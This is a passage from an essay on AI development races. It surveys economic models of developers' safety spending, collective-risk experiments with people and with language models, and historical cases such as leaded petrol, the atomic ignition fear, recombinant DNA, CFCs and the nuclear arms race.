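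A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete pause, but a milder rule would still help. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring developers to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities. In Gan's model, a 5% limit on all three developers lowers the risk to 40%, even if safety research stays at 5%. If the limit applies to only one developer, the risk is 65%.

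### Open findings and audited safety

Gan also considers what would happen if every developer published its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer affect the prize. Each developer's research would bring the finishing date forward for all developers and add to a hazard they all share, so its share of the benefit would match its share of the danger. Developers would then slow to 0.06%, the same as under a common rule, without anyone imposing a limit.

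This works only if developers publish everything immediately. A delay gives the publisher a head start, and keeping research private brings back the rivalry. The findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The only danger it includes is that AI fails or that people lose control of it, so it doesn't count the harm criminals might do with published methods.

Safety audits don't remove the rivalry between developers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan argues that it therefore won't slow the race, although it could make developers do more safety work. If every developer devoted 25% to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the racing developers would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. That is slightly lower than the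 57% risk if one developer nearly stopped, so audits could be worth having even if nobody slows down. However, the accord doesn't require anyone to devote 25% to safety. If every developer did so and also followed a common rule, the risk would be about 4%.

More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of safety research yielded 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. But the developers would raise their research share to 61%, and the risk would be 66%. Faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the safety gain in the cases Gan tried.

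### Dearer or cheaper computing power

Computing power grows at a fixed rate in Gan's model, but a government could change its price with a tax or subsidy. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies how that price affects safety. In the paper's model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance, which helps it win. A 1% increase in the computing power used for safety raises the odds of avoiding a disaster by α%. A 1% increase in the computing power used for performance raises performance by β%, and each 1% increase in performance lowers those odds by θ%.

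When the developers are identical, a higher price makes them safer only if

θ > α/β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer has an even chance of avoiding a disaster. If θ is 1.5, doubling the computing power for both purposes lowers that chance to about 46%, so cheaper computing power increases the danger. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 54%, and a tax on computing power would do harm. Jensen and his co-authors solved the model numerically and checked this rule at many combinations of values but did not prove it.

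They also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy may only intensify the race. The result depends on a fixed prize. A developer that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake might spend the subsidy on performance.

Jensen and colleagues find that in many cases it is safer to help the developer with less to lose in a catastrophe than its rival with more to lose. The developer with more to lose is more careful, and helping it pushes the careless one to cut corners to keep up. If the careless developer gets the help instead, its lead lets it spend more on safety, and the careful one gives up fewer precautions to catch up than the careless one would. The advice can change when developers differ in how hard they think safety is. If only the winner's system can cause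 a disaster and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, the help should go to its rival.

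## Experiments with people and AI models facing a common loss

Fudenberg and Koh predict that selfish rivals will hold back if the danger is great enough. The firms in their model calculate perfectly, which real people don't. Researchers have tested how people behave in similar situations by giving them money that they can lose together. Most of these experiments are about climate change, but they are relevant here because they test whether people give something up to avoid a disaster that would hit them all.

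### Savings that a whole group can lose

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the students kept the money they had not paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the group.

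A fair share of the target was €20 per student, half of what each had received. The table compares what a student could expect if everyone paid this share and if nobody paid.

| Chance of losing everything | Everyone pays a fair share | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups facing a 10% risk were right not to reach the target, because reaching it cost more than they could expect to lose by missing it. At 50%, students would end up with the same amount on average whether everyone paid or nobody did. At 90%, each student could expect to end up with five times as much if everyone paid as if nobody did, but half the groups still missed the target, most of them narrowly.

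This is a trust dilemma. When the risk is 90% and the other five students have paid €100 between them, the sixth can pay the remaining €20 and be certain of keeping €20, or pay nothing and expect to keep €4 on average. If the others have paid nothing, he can't reach the target even with all of his €40, so he should keep it. A greater shared danger produced more restraint in this experiment, but it didn't always make the students trust each other.

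The students could see each other's payments but could not talk. In a later game of the same kind, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Players determined to contribute nothing ignored the messages.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's students knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know this. They divided 400 students into groups of ten and let each student buy up to 20 poker chips for the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed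 a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In both groups that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. In ten other groups, the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided it.

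Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Nine of ten groups bought so few that the loss was certain, and the tenth had a 93% chance of it. Groups that knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss did almost as badly. In both conditions, students proposed targets averaging about 166 chips, higher than those in groups with a known threshold, but bought only about half that many.

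The cause was how much a single chip was worth to the student who bought it. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group is about to reach it exactly, a student who holds back one expensive chip saves a net €0.95, since the chip would have paid €0.05, but makes a €15 loss certain. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, holding back the same chip raises the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, an expected cost to the student of €0.15. The student is therefore better off keeping the money, even though the chip would be worth €2 to the group.

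In the formula d × L > C, a vague threshold makes d smaller. The catastrophe is just as bad and the group can still prevent it, but each member's restraint does little to make it less likely.

By this reasoning, cooperation should break down when the range of uncertainty is wider than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, which is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges narrower and wider than this, with ten groups of ten students for each range. The table's second column gives the value of one more chip to its buyer when the total is within the range, including the €0.05 payment.

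| Threshold | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Outcome for the ten groups | Students who bought at least as many as pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last one needed | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 were sure to avoid it, 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None avoided it, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

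The break comes between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicts. The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and are not an independent confirmation. However, the students were more generous than purely selfish players, who would have bought nothing beyond the break. Many bought exactly ten chips, the number they could get cheaply. If everyone had done so, the total would have been 100, which is where the chance of avoiding the loss starts to rise in the widest range.

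AI developers are in a similar position to the groups with the widest range. Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it could cause a catastrophe, so no developer knows whether its next model will be that capable. A developer might reasonably take the easy precautions and skip those that would delay it by months.

But the dividing line depends on the size of the loss. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would have made full cooperation an equilibrium even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. They didn't test a loss that large. A developer who expects to lose his life may therefore hold back under far more uncertainty than these students could tolerate. Buying nothing would still be an equilibrium, so the players would need to trust each other, as Milinski's students did.

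### A race in which only the winner can crash

Players in the climate games gain nothing by getting ahead of each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added a prize for the leader. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 completed the experiment.

Each person played a company competing with one other company to develop a new technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. If both players chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

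The race lasted at least five rounds. Each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the players could not tell when it would end. The average length is therefore nine rounds, though the instructions mistakenly gave it as ten. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied received 50 points each.

Choosing Unsafe also increased a player's risk of a setback at the end. A player who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. A player who chose it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

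Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it wiped out only that player's own earnings from the race. The loser kept all their earnings, however recklessly the winner had behaved. The experiment therefore tests how players respond to a private risk and provides no direct evidence about shared risk.

This changes the best response to a reckless rival. Suppose the rival chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. A player who does the same will tie and earn 68 points, but has only a 10% chance of keeping them, so he can expect 6.8. If he chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe in the other eight, he finishes half a step behind but keeps 16.6 points for certain, so he does better by losing on purpose. If the winner's setback also wiped out the loser's points, he could expect only about 1.7 points for finishing second. An AI developer that let a reckless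 rival win would face this worse outcome, because the rival's catastrophe would harm it too.

Fernández Domingos and Han had expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. The researchers then added the 10% treatment, in which players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. (The caption to one of their charts states this difference the wrong way round.)

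The higher figure at 10% is weak evidence that private danger restrains people. The players in that treatment took part later than those in the other two, and 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the players who faced a maximum risk of 60%. When Fernández Domingos and Han adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant.

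The players may not have been as reckless as these figures suggest, because the 90% maximum risk makes choosing Unsafe occasionally look more dangerous than it was. Against a rival that always chose Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would win outright with only a 10% risk of a setback. That player could expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. The rules gave people a strong reason to take a small extra risk to get slightly ahead, much like the increments in Shulman's ratchet.

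The paper's title overstates the evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices. That finding comes from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next. This effect is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate goes in the opposite direction, with those who were ahead somewhat more likely to choose it again.

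The rival's last move was a better guide to what a player would do next. When the two were about level and the player had last chosen Safe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had chosen Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that this association may not be causal, since both players' choices depend on everything that has happened in the race so far.

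People's willingness to gamble made no clear difference to how they played. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a chance of either a large win or almost nothing, and the choice did not predict how often they played Unsafe. Barrett and Dannenberg also found that risk-averse students behaved much like the others. In both experiments, people's situation mattered more than their general attitude to risk. This gives some support to Shulman's view that competition can push even careful developers to go faster, though neither experiment studied developers.

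### Language models in the same race

Researchers have started to use language models in place of human subjects. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven models play Fernández Domingos and Han's game and compared the results with the human data.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' averages ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were also low, at 22% and 33%, while all three Gemini models were above 70%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, at 54%.

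Some people played as cautiously or as recklessly as any model, but the models were more extreme because most of them played much the same way from one race to the next. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found people's races in all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

Claude Opus 5 also reacted much more strongly to danger than people did. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The model would therefore be a poor substitute for human players, who hardly distinguished between 60% and 90%. A company that relied on such a model for strategic advice might get more cautious recommendations than its own executives would make, as long as the danger was private and the model was told how large it was.

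The advice would also depend on how the company described itself. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues added a sentence about the executive's appetite for risk to the prompt. Changing that description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. Its choices also changed when Pham and colleagues presented the same rules with a different story.

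Two of the models played races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither took steadily more risk as rivals were added, unlike the developers in Gan's model. But the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of companies, so these races don't isolate the effect of extra competition.

Rank mattered for only one of the two models. Without any description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84% and 87% of the time. Pham and colleagues call all of their findings exploratory and note that the game leaves out collective harm. So a rival's setback could not harm the models, or the human players before them.

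### Playing for a company or a country

All of these games involve small sums that the researchers supplied. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student an extra €20 that could not be spent on chips, so that nobody would lose money overall. A player who misjudged the danger went home with less money, while an AI developer who misjudges it could die. The prizes are just as unrealistic, since £2 is worth far less than control of the most powerful technology in the world. The experiments can show whether people respond to a higher risk, a clearer threshold or a rival's last move, but they can't show how strong the fear of death must be to outweigh a prize like that.

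The students were also playing for themselves, whereas executives act for shareholders and answer to a board. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports a version of Milinski's game in which some players represented others. In the first game, 9 of 15 groups of six reached the target when players risked only their own money, but only 5 of 15 did when six randomly chosen representatives each played for a group. The representatives contributed less, possibly because acting for others made them more competitive. Total contributions no longer differed in the second and third games. If executives behave the same way, experiments on individuals may overstate how much a shared danger would initially restrain a company.

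Role-play exercises resemble the decisions of companies and governments more closely, though the players have even less at stake. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and AI companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to build AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three lead facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

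The companies usually ended up racing. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when governments intervened, for example by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Even when players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, deception was common. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so a race did not always have a single winner. When one bloc pulled ahead, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. Those players treated a rival's victory as a danger in itself, as did the teams with high enmity in the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

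These are the facilitators' impressions, without a comparison group. The designers built the game around race-like conditions, so players could be expected to race. But they also designed it to make people more aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and that awareness did not usually stop the companies from racing.

The facilitators also noticed that companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority in private. Barrett and Dannenberg's students did something similar when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. They pledged slightly more chips than the students who knew the threshold, but 82% of them then bought fewer than they had pledged.

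## Earlier technologies whose makers were also at risk

The makers of several earlier technologies risked their health or their lives, unlike the players in these experiments, so their record is a better test of whether personal danger slows people down. It also shows whether AI is the first technology to threaten the people who build it.

Four questions help to compare the cases: whether the makers suffered the harm themselves, how soon they suffered it, whether they had a warning while they could still prevent the worst of it, and whether a maker could escape the harm by holding back.

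### Leaded petrol

People usually contrast AI developers, who share the risk of what they build, with makers of earlier technologies, who could avoid it. Tobacco fits this contrast, since an executive could protect himself by not smoking while his company sold as many cigarettes as before. Leaded petrol is a weaker example because it poisoned its inventor.

In December 1921, Thomas Midgley's laboratory at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", a fault that limited their power. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) recounts that several scientists warned the company about the compound. One of them, Charles Kraus, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". It had killed a member of his dissertation committee. When the US Public Health Service asked whether it might be a menace to the public, Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very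 seriously but had no experimental data.

In the winter of 1922–23, Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol, and three other laboratory workers had digestive trouble, low body temperatures and low blood pressure from handling tetraethyl lead, according to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Midgley was in bed with severe lead poisoning when a filling station sold the first tank of leaded petrol in February 1923.

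Midgley had suffered the harm early, and he could avoid more of it either by stopping or by leaving the concentrated compound to other people. He had a large financial incentive to continue, since he calculated that leaded petrol could take 20% of the market and earn about $36 million a year. In 1923 Irénée du Pont, whose company was to manufacture the compound, wanted his staff to treat the job "like a war order", because every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors.

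Factory workers now did the dangerous handling. Seven of them died in Ohio and New Jersey between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924, and hardly anyone outside the companies noticed. Then, in October 1924, workers at a new Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became delirious and violent, and five died within a week. Time reported that the poison seemed to build up unnoticed until a worker had taken a large and possibly fatal dose, so the men had felt nothing that would make them careful while they were in danger.

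At a press conference that month, Midgley defended the product by pouring the liquid over his hands and holding a bottle of it under his nose for a minute to show that it was harmless. He had been poisoned himself less than two years earlier.

Officials did more to slow the business than the makers did. New Jersey closed the plant, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. But in January 1926 an expert committee found no good grounds for a ban, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead. The committee had warned that widespread use might prove more dangerous and asked for the investigation to continue, but the lead industry dominated the research for the next forty years. The makers had told the government that no alternative existed, although their own laboratory had studied alcohol blends that prevented knocking just as well.

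The exhaust was a slower danger, and staying out of the factory protected nobody from it. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere held 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Company directors breathed that air too. They could have removed most of the danger by giving up the additive, because a few companies controlled it and about 90% of American petrol contained it between 1930 and 1976. But each director bore a tiny share of the harm, while the companies kept a large share of the profit. Here b is far greater than h, and the makers behaved as the formula predicts. Leaded petrol left the American market only in 1986, ten years after a court upheld the government's restrictions on it.

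### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 a small group of American physicists briefly thought that an atomic bomb might kill everyone, which leaded petrol could never have done. Edward Teller pointed out that a bomb would create heat never before known on Earth, which might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Their fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

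Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. (Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, date this visit to the summer of 1942, but Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts it in July 1943.)

If Teller was right, the bomb's makers would die instantly along with everyone else, and resigning would not save them. Ord points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that a secret German project could have set off the same disaster.

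The physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air. A nuclear fire can spread through air only if the hot region produces energy faster than it loses it. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, some of the energy passes to the surrounding electrons, which radiate it as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape without heating the air nearby. Teller and two colleagues compared the gains and losses at each temperature and described the results in a secret 1946 report. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they used a high estimate based on the size of the nuclei. Even with that estimate, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, though the margin shrank as the temperature rose.

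Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, never took seriously the danger that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In a 1991 interview printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), he said that he looked at the problem in 1942 and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him.

Wiescher and Langanke think the physicists could not rule out ignition before the first test, because they had no measurements of the reaction. Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer had agreed on the need for more experiments. But the accelerator that made the measurements dates from the early 1950s, years after the first bombs. The measurements showed that fusion was less likely than Teller's team had assumed. Since the team's estimate had already exaggerated the danger, the missing data mattered less than it might seem.

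Ord is more worried about errors that nobody thought to look for. Wartime secrecy meant that no outsider reviewed the work, and the people checking it wanted the bomb to succeed. In 1954, with more time and knowledge, American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 5 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing, and the explosion was three times as large. Fear for their own lives gives people a reason to check their calculations, but it doesn't help them notice a mistaken assumption.

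The best-known estimate of the risk, about three in a million, is also the least reliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the atomic bomb project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account and a later rebuttal by Bethe, who wrote that no such probability had ever existed because ignition was impossible. Nautilus doubts how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

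If Compton did set such a limit, selfish fear cannot explain it. At the $10 million value of a life that Jones uses, a three-in-a-million risk of death costs one person $30. Nobody would give up a weapon that might win a war to avoid so small a loss. Across the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, the expected loss was about 7,000 lives, fewer than the war killed on an average day. The limit makes sense only for someone who cared about the survival of humanity as well as the number of deaths. Compton seems to have cared about both, since he wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, that means his enmity was well below 1, even towards Hitler.

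Of these cases, this one best supports the idea that shared danger makes people careful. While racing a terrible enemy, the people in charge took the time to ask whether their invention would kill everyone. But asking took only a train journey and some work by a few physicists, and they could carry on after getting the answer. Nobody knows what they would have done if the physicists had calculated a 1% chance of killing everyone.

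The Manhattan Project lost its main rival before it had tested a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the project to deter Hitler from using one. *Rotblat Account* describes how he left before Christmas 1944, after it became clear that Germany did not have a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place in July.

In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Rotblat recalled that some colleagues had also planned to leave, but first wanted to see whether their calculations would work in practice. Others were thinking of the war with Japan. But the CERN Courier says it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb, and finds it remarkable how few people at the laboratory questioned whether to go on. By then the physicists thought the atmosphere was safe, so they were not ignoring a danger to themselves, but the episode does suggest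 that a project can continue after the rivalry that started it has ended.

On the German side, Hitler had heard about a similar danger from his armaments minister, Albert Speer. In Speer's account, which Ord quotes, Hitler joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire, but said that he would certainly not live to see it. A leader who expects to die before the disaster has nothing to lose from it. (Germany did not hold back out of fear. Its physicists doubted that they could build a bomb in time to affect the war.)

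### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists stopped some of their own work in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it inside bacteria, usually a species that also lives in the human gut. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might infect people. Laboratory staff would have been infected first, perhaps within days.

In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks better. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) cites the moratorium and the subsequent guidelines, which prohibited some experiments, as evidence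 that people can slow down a valuable technology.

Personal exposure may have helped, but several other things made the pause easier. It lasted only about seven months. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, dates from 1976, so the main reward in 1974 was publishing first. Public agencies paid for much of the research and could refuse to fund anyone who ignored the guidelines. Rivals also learned of each other's work from journals and conferences, which made secret racing difficult and unrewarding.

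A biologist who held back alone would have avoided an infection in his own laboratory but not an epidemic that began in another. The request to hold back therefore had to reach everyone with the necessary skills, and in 1974 there were few enough of them that it could. In effect, the biologists had a common rule almost from the start. Besides fearing infection, many of them hoped that regulating themselves would keep legislators from regulating them. The epidemic they had feared never came, and they later relaxed most of the rules.

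### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam packaging. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) explains that this light causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Managers at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, relied on the same ozone layer as everyone else, and leaving the business would not have fully protected them while other companies stayed in it.

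For more than a decade, DuPont argued for delay. In a 1986 statement, the company explained that it had thought there was time to finish the research before anyone was harmed, because the theory predicted only gradual damage. Because the harm was slow, it was easier to wait for proof, even though waiting gave the gases more time to accumulate.

Smith (1998) describes how DuPont led the industry's opposition to further controls until the mid-1980s, then lobbied from 1986 to 1988 for a binding international agreement and for deeper cuts than governments had first planned. *DU PONT*, a campaign group's much more critical case study, says that the company suspended its search for substitutes once Ronald Reagan became president and resisted effective controls even after governments had signed the treaty.

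The two accounts conflict about the last stage but agree more about 1987. The campaigners quote DuPont's 1987 testimony to Congress that no immediate crisis demanded "unilateral regulation". A law in the United States alone would have bound DuPont but not its foreign competitors, while a treaty would bind them all, so a company could consistently oppose such a law and support a treaty.

Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air* (1997), attribute the change to DuPont's economic interests, the political effect of the discovery of an ozone hole, and the threat of American regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont already had promising replacements. International limits offered it and a few other producers a chance at new, more profitable markets.

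In September 1987, 46 nations adopted a treaty in Montreal that aimed to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would phase them out. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company had already introduced substitutes for foam packaging and for cleaning electronic circuits. The same newspaper's *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported that the packaging industry expected its replacements to cost slightly more, but not enough for consumers to notice. So the cost of holding back, C, had become small by the time DuPont did so.

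The treaty also shifted competition between companies toward safer products, so governments did not have to end the rivalry. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* described a worldwide race to develop substitutes, in which small firms such as Petroferm in Florida hoped to make money from new solvents. The 1987 treaty was only a partial solution, as Falkner (2005) says, but governments strengthened it over the following years, and production of ozone-depleting substances eventually fell by 99%.

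Personal risk doesn't explain why DuPont's managers began to change their position on CFCs only in 1986, because they had faced the same risk since 1974, when scientists first warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. The ozone hole may have convinced some of them that the danger was real, but it was over Antarctica, far from their offices in Delaware, and it threatened the company's political position more than the managers' own health.

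### The nuclear arms race

A nuclear war could kill the leaders who started it. It might also cool the climate enough to ruin harvests around the world, and Ord considers it possible that humanity would not survive. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless built so many weapons that the world had about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s.

Some of the scientists foresaw the arms race. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed bringing the Soviet Union into the bomb project as a partner. President Roosevelt was interested, but Winston Churchill distrusted the Soviets and blocked the idea. Ord thinks the Allies would have lost little by making the offer, because Soviet spies already had the secrets.

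In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude from this in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that policy on such technology may look more like "muddling through" than grand strategy.

By 1949 Oppenheimer opposed developing a hydrogen bomb because he thought it would lead to an arms race. On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the weapon to continue, four days after the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed in writing to spying for the Soviet Union. Six weeks later, Truman ordered an all-out programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the Fuchs affair definitely influenced the second order. Bethe dismissed as nonsense the popular story that Fuchs had given the Soviets useful secrets about the hydrogen bomb. The United States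 may have hurried partly because it overestimated its rival, as with the missile gap a few years later.

A leader also has to know about a danger in order to fear it. Truman disliked discussing nuclear weapons, and neither he nor most of his senior officials knew how large the American stockpile had become, according to the forum post *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*.

Better information would probably not have stopped the build-up, because building a warhead did not endanger its owner the way using one would. Each side could believe that more weapons made an attack on it less likely. In Tan's model of nuclear deterrence, the fear of retaliation gives a state a reason not to strike, but no reason to own fewer weapons. Shared danger may therefore have restrained the use of nuclear weapons while encouraging their production. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, which fits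 the claim that fear has deterred their use, although moral revulsion, a lack of good targets and luck may all have contributed.

Fear and agreed limits were most clearly linked after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war. Within a year they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But the total number of warheads kept growing for more than twenty years.

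Later treaties limited missile launchers in 1972 and abolished a whole class of missiles in 1987. Satellites and inspections made these agreements easier to trust. Truman's government had had few options for arms control, partly because Stalin resisted opening his country to inspectors. The expense of the weapons and large public protests also pushed governments towards agreement. When an interviewer asked Oppenheimer in 1965 about talks to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, he said they were twenty years too late and should have begun the day after the first test.

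### Where AI differs

The table sets these cases beside AI. Leaded petrol has two rows because the factory and the exhaust were different dangers.

| Technology | Who among the makers was exposed? | How soon? | Was there a warning in time? | Could a maker escape by holding back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Those who smoked | Decades | Yes | Yes, by not smoking |
| Leaded petrol, factory | Midgley and plant workers | Days to months | Yes | Yes |
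| Leaded petrol, exhaust | All of them, mildly | Years to decades | Yes, but disputed | Only if the whole industry stopped |
| Atomic bomb igniting the air | All of them, fatally | At once | Only from a calculation | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Laboratory staff first | Days or weeks | Only from reasoning | In part |
| CFCs | All of them, mildly | Decades | Yes, but disputed | No |
| Nuclear war | Nearly all of them | Hours to months | Yes | No |
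| AI catastrophe | All of them in the worst case | Unknown, perhaps years | Disputed | No, if a rival continues |

Earlier technologies also endangered their makers, and each feature of the danger from AI has a precedent. In 1942, physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, including those who had refused to work on it. But that disaster would have happened immediately, so nobody could have benefited from the bomb first, and a few people could largely settle by hand calculation whether it was possible. Nobody has a similar calculation for AI. The danger from CFCs was slow and disputed, and no single company could escape it, but it did not threaten to kill the managers of the companies that made them.

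AI developers could lose everything in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason for restraint. But they may expect years of profit first, and they can find experts who say that no catastrophe will come, which makes the loss easier to discount. If one developer withdraws, its rivals may still expose it to the danger, so it is harder for any developer to reduce the risk alone.

No maker in the six earlier cases gave up a large prize alone out of fear for their own life. The bomb physicists made a check that took little effort, and the biologists accepted a short pause that covered nearly all their rivals. DuPont left a declining business after a treaty had bound its competitors and when substitutes were in development. The nuclear powers accepted limits that applied to both sides. The makers of leaded petrol had fewer rivals and known substitutes, but they kept selling it until the law stopped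 them.

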